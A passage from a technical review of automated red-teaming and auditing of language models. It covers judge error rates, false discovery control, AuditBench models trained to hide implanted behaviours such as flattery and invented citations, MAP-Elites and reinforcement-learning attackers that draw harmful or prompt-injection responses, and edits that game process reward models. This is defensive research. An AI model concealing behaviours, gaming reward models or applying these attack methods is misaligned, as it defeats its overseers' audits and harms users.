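In the 1,000-answer example, this gives 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.068, more than three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two target models that both produce harmful responses half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.46. It makes different mistakes on the second model, catching 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flagging 30% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 0.60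 and the second model wrongly appears less safe.

They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each target model and attack method. One can use those rates to solve the formula for α, provided they were measured on the kind of output the search produces. The requests also need checking. They found that, of ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities in one published set, complying with seven would be a borderline policy violation and complying with two would not be a violation.

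### Controlling the false discovery rate

The team will usually want to report patterns, such as "when asked about little-known people, the model invents references more than 20% of the time". One invented reference isn't enough to establish a pattern like this, and if the team tests a hundred such claims, some will pass by chance. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to limit how many of the reported patterns are false.

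The false discovery proportion is the number of false discoveries divided by all discoveries, or zero if there are none. If the team reports ten patterns and three are false, the proportion is 30%. The false discovery rate is the expected value of this proportion over repeated runs of the whole procedure. Even when the rate is below 10%, the proportion in a single run can be higher.

The method, called DISCO, measures the evidence for a pattern as a bet against the claim that the pattern doesn't exist. Each pattern starts with a stake of 1. After each batch of queries, a statistical test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no pattern. DISCO converts the p-value into a multiplier for the stake, $\kappa p^{\kappa-1}$. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Two batches at 0.01 would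 bring the stake from 1 to 25.

At the end, DISCO sorts the stakes and accepts the top *k* patterns, where *k* is the largest number for which

$$k\cdot E^{[k]}\ \ge\ \frac{K}{\alpha}$$

Here $E^{[k]}$ is the *k*-th largest stake, *K* is the number of patterns tested and α is the allowed false discovery rate. Suppose α is 0.1, the team has tested ten patterns, and the largest stakes are 60, 40, 35 and 8. The threshold, *K*/α, is 100. Multiplying each stake by its rank gives 60, 80, 105 and 32. The third product is the only one of these to reach the threshold, so the team accepts the three patterns with the largest stakes. If the team had had to fix *K* at 20 in advance, the threshold would have been 200 and it would have accepted none.

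Earlier procedures of this kind require *K* in advance. DISCO can use the number actually tested because it restricts the information available to the search. The part that chooses the next pattern receives only a coarse level of each stake, never the model's outputs, and testing of a pattern stops when its stake reaches a ceiling or after a fixed number of batches. The published guarantee includes a correction for the small chance that a false pattern reaches the ceiling.

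Madras and colleagues tested DISCO on two text tasks and three image tasks. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. Another was to find prompts that make an image generator favour cats of a certain colour. Language models proposed the patterns, and each method was allowed the same number of queries. The researchers then retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. The table gives averages per run, with the permitted rate set at 10% for the methods that control it.

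| Method | Text: reported | Text: confirmed | Text: false discovery rate | Images: reported | Images: confirmed | Images: false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, no statistical test | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% | 8.1 | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent, then a test | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% | 2.7 | 2.4 | 10% |
| Each pattern tested separately | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1% | 6.1 | 5.9 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | under 1% | 7.1 | 6.9 | 1% |

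The investigator agent, a language model that queries the target and keeps a research log, was among the better methods without a statistical test. Asking the target model about its own behaviour gave a false discovery rate of 93% on the text tasks. Using half the budget for a statistical test afterwards lowered the false discovery rates, but the five methods that originally had no test lost an average of 36% of their true discoveries.

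Madras and colleagues have good evidence that testing during the search works better than trusting an agent's judgement. Their evidence for DISCO's particular guarantee is weaker, because testing each pattern separately, with no control of the false discovery rate, did about as well in these experiments. On a task about symmetrical images, DISCO confirmed 1.05 patterns per run, while the investigator agent without a test had 2.25 confirmed.

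The guarantee also protects only against chance results. A judge that consistently mistakes obscure references for invented ones would make the same mistake in all 100 new queries. Madras and colleagues add that a pattern may not hold when someone generates the prompts differently. DISCO doesn't reward variety, so two patterns about similar dishes count as two discoveries.

### Models with a known answer

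Replication can show that a reported behaviour is real, but not what the search missed. Checking for misses requires knowing what there was to find, so researchers can train a behaviour into a model and see whether an auditor who doesn't know about it finds it.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit to it. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations about AI safety and a hidden preference for one country's interests. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before being trained not to, and on about 2% after the stronger of the two methods.

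The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and use one additional tool. After each investigation it named up to ten suspected behaviours, and a classifier checked whether any matched the implanted one. Each of the 13 configurations had 16 runs per model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone, and in 51.6% to 58.0% with the three best tools. Those tools all had a second language model write a varied batch of inputs for the target. When the agent wrote the inputs for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with chat alone. Tools that inspect or alter the target's internal activity helped on some of the easier models but did not match the best three overall.

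Results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditing method tested on only one kind of model could therefore look far better than it is.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that useful evidence often failed to lead the agent to the right conclusion, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent hardly used a good tool, or misread clear signs of a behaviour. One tool, meant to make the target model more honest, led it to report faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these. The success rate with that tool was 22.3%, well below plain chat. A search that fills an archive would face the same difficulty, since someone still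 has to read the entries and recognise what they have in common.

None of the 13 configurations keeps an archive or selects for novelty, and there seems to be no published test of a quality-diversity search on AuditBench. The success of varied inputs is encouraging for such a search, but a single varied batch is much simpler than an archive, and the experiment doesn't show that an archive would improve on it. A fair test would give both methods the same number of calls to the target model and choose the descriptor without looking at the list of 14 behaviours.

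AuditBench would measure only part of what such a search must do well. The agent succeeds if any one of its ten guesses is correct, so wrong guesses don't lower its score. We can't simply count the other nine as false, because some may describe quirks that the original model already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. They also warn that behaviours implanted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise on their own.

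## Does quality-diversity search find more behaviours than other methods?

Without tests on models with known hidden behaviours, the evidence that quality-diversity search finds more behaviours than other methods comes from running several methods on the same target model and comparing the results. A fair comparison needs the same number of queries and the same judge for each method. Differences in these also make attack success rates from different studies hard to compare.

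The comparison also needs a measure of diversity that no method optimises directly. Suppose the team counts how many of its six cells MAP-Elites and an ordinary prompt optimiser each filled. Only MAP-Elites is designed to fill those cells, so a higher count would mostly show that it works as designed. It would be fairer to pool all the wrong answers, hide which method produced each one, ask people to group them by what the model did, and count how many groups each method reached.

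Published comparisons mostly fail this last condition. Some, such as EvoFlint's comparison with X-Teaming, don't measure diversity at all.

### MAP-Elites on grids of prompts

*Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared MAP-Elites with four other ways of finding prompts that draw harmful responses: random sampling, PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR repeatedly refines a prompt, TAP explores a branching tree of refinements, and GCG optimises strings of characters, using the target model's internals where these are available. Each method had 15,000 queries per target model.

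The archive was a 25 by 25 grid of 625 cells. Its axes were two features of the prompt, which a language model scored from 0 to 1. Two judges scored each response in ten categories of harm, and the highest category score became the fitness. Munshi and colleagues counted a cell as harmful if its fitness was above 0.5. The table gives coverage, then the number of harmful cells.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5-Mini |
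|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 63.0%, 370 | 36.3%, 146 | 72.3%, 0 |
| PAIR | 61.4%, 291 | 63.2%, 73 | 58.6%, 0 |
| TAP | 41.8%, 255 | 25.6%, 68 | 30.1%, 0 |
| GCG | 7.2%, 173 | 34.7%, 0 | – |
| Random sampling | 5.3%, 30 | 0.8%, 3 | 9.0%, 0 |

(At least one of GCG's figures for Llama-3-8B must be wrong, because 7.2% of the grid is only 45 cells.)

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR had higher coverage than MAP-Elites, filling 395 cells compared with 227, but only 73 of its cells were harmful, compared with 146 for MAP-Elites. Someone looking for harmful responses would therefore prefer the MAP-Elites archive.

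As in Rainbow Teaming, both axes describe the prompt, so neither measure shows how many different things the target model did. For example, MAP-Elites covered more of the grid on GPT-5-Mini than on either other model, yet it found nothing that the judges scored as harmful. The judges had already scored every response in ten categories, so Munshi and colleagues could have measured the range of responses, though coarsely, by counting how many categories each method reached.

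The grid also favours MAP-Elites. Half of its mutations are designed to move a prompt along one of the two axes, while PAIR and TAP were designed only to find prompts that work. Even so, MAP-Elites covered only 1.6 percentage points more of the grid than PAIR on Llama-3-8B, and far less than PAIR on GPT-OSS-20B. Its lead in harmful cells is more impressive, but some of it may come from the fitness score. When Munshi and colleagues replaced the ten-category score with an ordinary toxicity classifier, MAP-Elites found 288 harmful cells on Llama-3-8B, about as many as PAIR.

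Chance may also account for part of the difference. Munshi and colleagues ran MAP-Elites three times on each of five other models, with 3,000 queries per run. The standard deviation in the number of harmful cells was 77 on Mistral Large 3 and 84 on Llama 4 Maverick, but under 2 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the main comparison, MAP-Elites led PAIR by 79 and 73 cells. These standard deviations can't be applied directly to that comparison, which used different models and budgets and has no reported standard deviation.

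The GPT-5-Mini result also needs caution because every method's highest score on that model was exactly 0.50. The scoring appears to average the judges' votes with their confidence, so a response that neither judge voted unsafe could not score above 0.50. The judges may therefore never have voted any response unsafe. MAP-Elites' mean score of 0.47 is so close to this maximum that the confidence figures may partly reflect how sure the judges were that a response was safe. If so, harmless responses would get moderate scores, and a map coloured by those scores would make them look dangerous.

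A smaller study from June 2026, *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, ran MAP-Elites but did not compare it with any other method. Its population of 30 evolved for at most 30 generations, or about 900 evaluations per target model. The targets, all already old, were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The search filled 36 of 216 cells.

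That 17% coverage may understate how much of the reachable grid the search explored. The grid has three features with six values each, but the first two are settings that the program chooses when it builds a prompt. The third is length, which can't vary much because the program assembles every prompt from templates and the same placeholder request. The first two features have only 36 combinations, so the program could have tried each one 25 times within the same budget. Without a comparison against that simpler method, it isn't clear that evolution helped. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best fitness was 0.4 for every type of prompt, so the search also had little to select on.

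### Attackers trained to vary their prompts

A different approach uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write adversarial prompts. Several projects also reward variety, because a model rewarded only for success tends to repeat a few prompts that work.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, used this reward for a prompt *x* that gets the response *y*:

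$$R(y)-\beta D_{\text{KL}}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_1B_{\text{words}}(x)+\lambda_2B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

*R* is the toxicity score that a classifier gives the response. The second term penalises the attacker for moving far from an ordinary language model, which discourages gibberish, and the third rewards it for writing prompts to which it assigns a low probability. The two *B* terms reward novelty. One falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls the more similar its embedding is to theirs.

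The embedding reward for a prompt is minus the sum of its similarities to all earlier prompts. A prompt with similarities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 to three earlier ones gets −1.2. If the attacker writes it again, the copy in the history adds 1 to the sum, and the reward drops to −2.2. The history therefore works like the archive in novelty search, although novelty search uses only the nearest neighbours.

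In tests on small models from 2023 and earlier, this attacker wrote more varied prompts than one trained without the novelty rewards. It got about as many toxic responses when the target model had to continue a text, and more when the target had to follow instructions. But Hong and colleagues measured variety by word overlap and embedding distance, the same two things they had rewarded. One baseline learned to make the target model's *responses* vary instead. Its prompts were less varied, as expected, but Hong and colleagues didn't report whether it found more kinds of response. A team searching for different behaviours might have preferred that baseline.

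Some of the responses flagged as toxic also look like classifier errors. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the attacker found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier flagged. The four responses that Hong and colleagues print in the main text are polite, muddled replies, yet the classifier gave them toxicity probabilities between 51% and 94%. An attacker rewarded for novelty could collect many such replies and appear to have found many weaknesses.

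OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* first uses a language model to generate thousands of goals for the attacker, each with its own test of success, and then uses reinforcement learning to train the attacker to achieve them. In the multi-step version, the attacker makes several attempts at the same goal and gets a higher reward if an attempt differs from the previous ones.

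Attempts at one goal share a topic, so the researchers also tried to reward differences in style alone. They removed the part of each prompt's embedding that lay in the same directions as the go
embeddings. If the goals differed only along the first of two dimensions, a prompt at (3, 4) would become (0, 4). The style reward depends on how far apart the remaining vectors are.

The table shows results against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over three trained versions of each method. Higher diversity values mean the prompts' embeddings were less alike.

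| Method | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Reward for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Separate goals, single step | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Multi-step, overall diversity reward | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Multi-step, style diversity reward | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

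Among the trained attackers, the one rewarded for overall diversity did best on overall diversity, and the one rewarded for style did best on style. The researchers rightly took this as a sign that the method worked as intended, but it also means that the choice of measure largely determines which version scores best. The first row gives another reason for caution, because the most varied prompts almost never succeeded.

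The researchers made two further checks that did not rely on embeddings. They read the prompts and found those from the curiosity method fairly uniform, even though it had scored higher on diversity than the attacker with no variety reward. They also measured how often each method's attacks achieved the specific goal assigned to the attacker. The rate was 15% for the single-step version, 3% for the multi-step versions, 1% for the curiosity method and zero for the attacker that had learned from success alone. The attackers had mostly learned to ignore their assigned goals and trigger a general content classifier, which also contributed to the reward. The multi-step versions therefore achieved their goals less often than the single-step version, although they scored higher on both measures of diversity.

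*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* adds a MAP-Elites grid of risk categories and attack styles to this kind of training. It trains several specialised attackers and stores their prompts in the grid. The attackers learn from a selection of the stored prompts, so rare combinations don't disappear from the training data. An attacker also receives a reward for producing the requested combination.

The paper argues that embeddings and word overlap miss meaningful differences between attacks, and reports improvements of about 26% in QD-score and 28% in coverage over earlier training methods. Both scores are calculated on the grid of two features that guided the new method's training, and the earlier methods were not designed to fill that grid. The risk category concerns the content of the response, so this grid comes closer to describing the target model's behaviour than one based on prompt features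 alone. But a category such as privacy violations can still include many different behaviours.

OpenAI's most recent attacker has no archive. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it mainly for prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or web page. The attacker receives a goal, tests attempts on a defending model and submits its best one. The defenders train at the same time and earn a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6.

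In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single trick would work on all of them. This encourages variety without requiring a measure of how similar two attacks are.

To check whether the attacks varied, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the attacker against nine fixed defenders and tried the attacks found for each one on the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. This is useful evidence because the reward did not depend on transfer. However, an attacker that found only one kind of attack per defender would produce the same pattern, so the test doesn't show how many kinds it can find against a single model. To judge variety within a single scenario, they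 rely on reading the attacks.

Wallace and colleagues have stronger evidence that GPT-Red finds attacks that work. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it succeeded more often than human attackers, partly because it could test its attempts on the defender. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for the task, roughly matched the human attackers when it had to submit a single attack without testing it, and did much better when it could test first. GPT-Red did better still, so the extra queries don't explain all of its advantage.

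| System | What earns a reward for variety | How the researchers measured diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven attacker | Prompts unlike earlier ones in wording and embedding | Word overlap and embedding distance between prompts |
| OpenAI's 2024 attacker | Attempts unlike previous ones in embedding | Embedding similarity, overall and for style |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | Producing the requested risk category and attack style | QD-score and coverage for the same features |
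| GPT-Red | No direct reward, but many different defenders | Transfer between defenders and reading the attacks |

Each row uses a different measure, so the published results can't be ranked by diversity. All four systems also start with some definition of success. GPT-Red, for example, receives a goal with each scenario and looks for a way to achieve it, much as investigator agents look for prompts that produce a given response. Finding many ways to cause a known failure is useful for training a model to resist attacks, but it doesn't reveal failures that nobody has specified.

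### Testing ordinary applications

*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, September 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison. It looked for failures in navigation assistants, assistants that control a car's functions, and the safety of language models on their own. For example, a driver might ask for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4, and the assistant might recommend a Chinese one or invent a restaurant.

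The search represents each test as a list of features, such as the cuisine, the minimum rating and how politely the driver speaks. A language model turns the list into a request, the application responds, and a judge scores the response. For navigation and car control, the program also directly compares the result with the request. The search then recombines and alters the features of the tests that came closest to failing.

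The diversified version adds an archive of failures. A failure enters only if its request is far enough, in embedding distance, from every stored request. Distance from the archive is also an additional search objective. The search replaces some of its weakest tests with new ones. In the greedy variant, it draws several candidates for each replacement and keeps the one farthest from the archive.

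Sorokin and colleagues compared the versions on 18 combinations of application and language model, with six two-hour runs each. They pooled the failures from all methods and grouped them by the embeddings of the request and response together. A method's coverage was the share of these groups it reached. They calculated coverage on equal-sized random samples of each method's failures, so that a method couldn't score higher just by finding more of them.

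The table gives failures per run and coverage, averaged over the language models tested in each application. The diversified search is the greedy variant.

| Application | Undiversified search | Diversified search | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety | 207 failures, 50% | 120 failures, 58% | 77 failures, 65% |
| Navigation, open-source | 136 failures, 75% | 91 failures, 86% | 50 failures, 82% |
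| Navigation, BMW | 196 failures, 94% | 147 failures, 99% | 125 failures, 94% |
| Car control, open-source | 90 failures, 47% | 50 failures, 50% | 25 failures, 54% |

On a fifth application, BMW's prototype for car control, coverage was 95% for undiversified search and 96% for both diversified search and random sampling. Averaged over all five applications, it was 72% for undiversified search and 78% for the other two. Search that rewarded diversity found fewer but more varied failures than undiversified search, though they were no more varied than those found by random sampling.

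This measure is more independent of the search's reward than those in the previous comparisons. The reward was for distance between requests, whereas the groups also depended on the responses. The reward and the measure still overlap, because similar requests tend to produce similar embeddings of the whole exchange. The methods also had equal time rather than equal numbers of queries, so a method with more overhead may have run fewer tests.

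Another problem is that the equal samples measure how varied a typical set of failures is, not how many kinds of failure each method found in two hours. Suppose an application has 30 equally common kinds of failure, and random sampling finds 20 failures while a search finds 40 that are just as varied. A sample of 20 from either method would cover about 15 kinds on average, but all 40 failures from the search would cover about 22.

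By that reasoning, the diversified search probably found more kinds of failure than random sampling on several applications, because it found more failures and they were about as varied. Its advantage over undiversified search is less certain. On model safety, undiversified search found 207 failures and diversified search found 120, so the larger set may have covered as many groups in total, even if a typical sample from it was more repetitive. Comparing samples of equal size doesn't show which search found more kinds of failure overall, which is what a team with a fixed budget would want to know.

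Judge errors could also make random sampling look more varied than it was. On one of the safety models, random sampling found about 21 failures per run, while runs across the study averaged roughly 900 tests. When failures are this rare, false positives can make up a large share of them. Those false positives may be scattered over many topics, which would raise coverage. On a benchmark of safety responses, the judge had an F1 score of 0.79, which combines how many failures it catches with how many of its flags are right.

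### Auditors that start from written instructions

Petri and Bloom, two auditing tools from Anthropic, use language models to do much of the work of testing another model. With Petri, a researcher writes instructions describing situations to explore. An auditor model then holds conversations with the target model, and a judge scores the transcripts for a list of concerning behaviours. With Bloom, the researcher describes one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often it occurs. Both tools' findings depend heavily on what the researcher thought to ask for.

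AlphaPetri is a proposal to evolve Petri's starting instructions automatically. It would keep one archive of high-scoring instructions and another of varied ones, reject near-copies before testing them, and favour behaviours that had rarely appeared. In a small pilot by its developers, 4 of 15 evolved instructions led the target model to deceive the user, compared with 5 of 15 written by people. With so few instructions, even 9 successes out of 15 would not have been significantly better than 4. The pilot also counted the categories of concerning behaviour that each set triggered, and the developers describe the results as comparable. The main reason for adding an archive is to find more kinds of behaviour, but there is no sign yet that evolved instructions find more than those written by people.

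## What does a well-filled archive say about behaviours not yet found?

A nearly full archive can still miss the worst behaviour. If 96 of 100 cells hold an elite, that behaviour may belong in one of the four empty cells, or in a filled cell where the search found only a milder example.

### Visited, broken and repaired cells

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) work out which claims coverage can support. Process reward models score each step of a worked solution, for example to a maths problem. Developers use the scores to choose between solutions or to train other models, so an edit that makes a correct solution wrong but raises its score is a problem. Shihab and Afrin call such an edit an exploit and measure its severity by the increase in score, on a scale from 0 to 1. They searched for exploits with MAP-Elites on a grid of 25 cells,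 one for each combination of five kinds of edit and five edit sizes.

An archive can have three kinds of coverage. Visitation coverage is the fraction of cells in which the search tested at least one candidate. Exploit coverage is the fraction in which it found an exploit. Robustness coverage is the fraction for which someone has repaired the model and then proved that no exploit in the cell exceeds a stated severity.

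An archive can be well filled without containing any harmful behaviour. In Munshi and colleagues' comparison, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the grid for GPT-5-Mini but found no harmful cells. Exploit coverage also doesn't measure severity. In Shihab and Afrin's study, a reward model from the RLHFlow project had exploits in all 25 cells, but the largest raised the score by no more than 0.005. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had exploits in only ten cells, but the largest raised the score by 0.294. A third model had an exploit coverage of zero because the program failed to read its scores and recorded them all as zero. Shihab and Afrin excluded that result, but someone who saw only the coverage figure might have thought the model was robust.

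Robustness coverage is the only one of the three that limits what remains to be found, and it is much harder to obtain. Training a model on a stored exploit doesn't prove that the exploit's cell is safe, because a fresh search may find others there, as it did with Rainbow Teaming. A fresh search that finds nothing is better evidence, but not proof.

### Why coverage limits the average but not the worst case

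Suppose the team has such a proof for a fraction ρ of the cells, where no severity exceeds ε. Let *U* be the highest severity left in the other cells. Then

$$\text{average severity}\ \le\ \rho\,\varepsilon+(1-\rho)\,U$$

With 96 of 100 cells proved to be at most 0.02 and nothing known about the other four, *U* could be 1. The average is then at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 1, or about 0.06, and at most 4% of cells can exceed 0.02. (*U* has to be the severity after the repair, because training on some cells can make others worse.)

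The worst cell can still have a severity of 1. If every cell started at 1 and the team repaired 96 of them perfectly, the other four would still be at 1. A bound on the worst case therefore needs more information than the fraction of cells repaired.

Shihab and Afrin illustrate this with a simulated grid of 576 cells whose severities they knew in advance. MAP-Elites explored the grid, and at each checkpoint they set the severity of every cell it had reached to 0.017, as if a repair had worked perfectly. The last column shows what the worst severity would be if it shrank in proportion to the unfilled part of the grid.

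| Evaluations | Coverage | Worst severity left | Worst severity if proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.000 | 0.727 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.954 | 0.467 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.954 | 0.197 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.616 | 0.057 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.149 | 0.019 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.017 | 0.017 |

Between 55% and 82% coverage, the severity of the worst remaining behaviour didn't change. At 96% coverage, it was more than ten times what the proportional rule predicts. The simulation assumed perfect repair, so it only checks the arithmetic, and real training would leave more unrepaired.

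Even the bound on the average needs care, because it counts every cell equally. If one of the four unrepaired cells covers 30% of what users ask, the average severity that users face could be 0.3 or more. Shihab and Afrin give a version of the formula that weights each cell separately, but to set the weights, the team has to know how often each kind of case comes up.

### A guarantee for the worst case

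Bounding the worst case requires two further facts. The severity must change smoothly, so that similar cases have similar severities, and the team must know how far any possible case can be from the nearest one it has tested. If every tested case has a severity of at most ε after the repair, then

$$\text{worst severity}\ \le\ \varepsilon+L\,r$$

Here *L* is the most that severity can change per unit of distance, and *r* is the largest distance from any possible case to its nearest tested case. If ε is 0.02, *L* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.2, no case can have a severity above 0.12. Testing more cases helps only if it reduces *r*, so a hundred tests in one corner of the space help little more than one test there.

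Both facts are hard to establish for text. "Is 91 a prime number?" and "Is 97 a prime number?" differ by one digit, but a model that answers yes to both is wrong only about 91. Any distance measure that places these questions close together needs a very large *L*, which makes the bound useless. *r* has to cover every possible case, including kinds nobody has thought of. Two cases in the same cell can differ greatly in severity, so the distance between cells isn't enough.

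Shihab and Afrin put their measurements for the Qwen reward model into the formula, but stressed that the result is not a guarantee. They used 0.46 for *L*, the largest value they had observed, although the true value may be higher. The formula gave 0.48, worse than any exploit the search had found, whether 5, 10, 15 or 20 of the 25 cells had been tested. The result fell to 0.02 only when all 25 cells were included, because *r* did not shrink until every kind of edit had been tested.

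### Exploits and repairs on real reward models

In the main experiment, the search made 45 edits to each of 107 correct maths solutions. A reward model scores each step, so its user has to combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution. The search found 44 exploits when Shihab and Afrin averaged the Qwen model's step scores, but only one when they used the lowest step score instead.

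The reason is simple arithmetic. If *k* steps have a mean score of $\bar r$, adding *m* steps with a mean score of $\bar u$ changes the average by

$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar u-\bar r)$$

For example, adding four steps that score 0.9 to four steps with a mean of 0.6 raises the average to 0.75. If the lowest of the original steps scored 0.3, the minimum stays at 0.3, because adding steps can never raise a minimum. An edit can still raise it by rewriting the lowest-scoring step, so taking the minimum is not a complete defence. On a set of harder problems, the search found 41 exploits with the average and 19 with the minimum, and the largest increase was much smaller with the minimum (0.020 compared with 0.232).

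MAP-Elites also missed exploits that simpler methods found. With the same budget, random edits and an exhaustive pass through the grid each found exploits in 12 cells, while MAP-Elites found them in 10, so at least two cells that looked safe in its archive were not. The budget of 45 edits was more than enough to try all 25 cells, which made exhaustive testing easy. A search might do better on a grid too large to enumerate.

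Shihab and Afrin repaired the model by fine-tuning it on exploits from half of the problems, then ran a new search on the other half. The number of test problems with an exploit fell from 8 of 54 to between 2 and 4, depending on the training run. The largest score increase from an exploit fell proportionally less, by about a third to a half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212.

The archive doesn't seem to have caused the gain. Training on exploits from random edits, from exhaustive testing or from a list of only the strongest ones each left 2 of 54 problems with an exploit, which is at least as good as the result with the archive. Training on unedited solutions changed nothing. Shihab and Afrin attribute the gain to the fine-tuning and claim only that the archive gives an organised record of what they tested. All the exploits they trained on came from one kind of edit, so the experiment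 was unlikely to show a benefit from variety, and it doesn't show whether the repair works against other kinds.

### Estimating the unseen from repeated finds

Statisticians instead use how often items repeat in a sample to estimate what the sample has missed. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) traces one version of this problem to a naturalist who spent two years catching butterflies in Malaya in the 1940s and wanted to know how many new species a return trip would yield. Eriksson distinguishes this from two related questions: how likely the next butterfly is to be a new species, and how many species exist in total.

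Suppose the team has collected 200 wrong answers and sorted them into 40 groups by cause. Twelve groups contain a single answer and eight contain two. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next answer belongs to a new group is the number of groups seen once, $f_1$, divided by the number of answers, *n*:

$$\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{12}{200}=6\%$$

One way to understand this is to remove each of the 200 answers in turn and ask whether it would be new to a team that had only the other 199. Only the twelve answers that are alone in their groups would be new.

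For the total number of groups, Chao's estimator also uses $f_2$, the number of groups seen twice:

$$40+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=40+\frac{12^2}{2\times 8}=49$$

The estimate of the total rises when many groups have appeared once and few have appeared twice, because the sample is then still missing many groups. It tends to be too low, since it estimates the smallest total consistent with the counts. The two results are compatible, because nine missing groups that share 6% of the answers would average under 0.7% each, and a particular one would take about 150 more answers to appear.

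The Good-Toulmin estimator predicts how many new groups a second sample would add. For 20 more answers, it predicts about 0.1 × 12 − 0.01 × 8 = 1.1 new groups. Groups seen three or more times contribute almost nothing here. The estimator becomes unreliable once the second sample is larger than the first.

All these estimates are rough for a sample of this size. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes an error limit for Good-Turing that holds however the groups are distributed. With 200 answers, the estimate is within about 36 percentage points of the truth at 95% confidence. Reducing that limit to 5 points would take more than 10,000 answers. The actual error is usually much smaller than the limit. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) simulated software with 20 equally common defects. After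 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, and the true chance of meeting a new defect averaged 27.7%.

They recommend the estimate as a cautious upper bound for deciding when to release software, but it is an upper bound only on average. In the same simulation, the estimate from a single sample was at or above the true value 53% of the time. The estimate also doesn't measure severity. If the chance of a new group is 6%, the next new error could be trivial or the most serious yet.

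### Why a search breaks the estimates

The calculations assume that each find is an independent draw and that the chance of drawing each group stays the same. A quality-diversity search violates both assumptions, because it makes new candidates from earlier ones and favours those that differ from what it has stored.

Suppose the team rewrites the twelve questions whose answers were each alone in a group, and each new version produces the same error as before. There are now 212 answers and no group has only one, so the estimated chance of finding a new group drops from 6% to zero and Chao's estimate of the total number of groups drops from 49 to 40, even though the team has learned nothing about what it missed. If the team instead applies Good-Turing to an archive that keeps one elite per group, each of the 40 groups appears exactly once, and the estimated chance of finding a new group is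 100%. At the very least, the team must count the answers in each group before the archive discards any.

Software testers have met the same difficulty. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as the discovery of species and identifies the bias of a fuzzer that learns from its results as something to measure. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that methods based on overlap between samples do not work for fuzzing, because the samples aren't independent and it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw.

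Ecologists also look harder where they have already found something, and they have ways to correct for the resulting bias. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) proposes developing similar corrections for search-based testing. It also points out that testers, unlike ecologists, can compare predictions with results while the search is running. If the team's estimate implies two or three new groups in the next 50 answers and the search finds fifteen, the estimate is clearly wrong. A close match is weaker evidence that the estimate is right, because the search may be stuck in a region it has nearly exhausted.

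Another option is to treat each full run of the search as one draw. Eriksson notes that butterflies of one species tend to be caught together, so the days of an expedition are more plausibly independent than the individual butterflies. The team could run the search ten times, with different random seeds and separate archives, and count how many runs found each group. If 20 groups appeared in only one run each, an eleventh run should find about 20/10 = 2 new ones, by the same reasoning as before.

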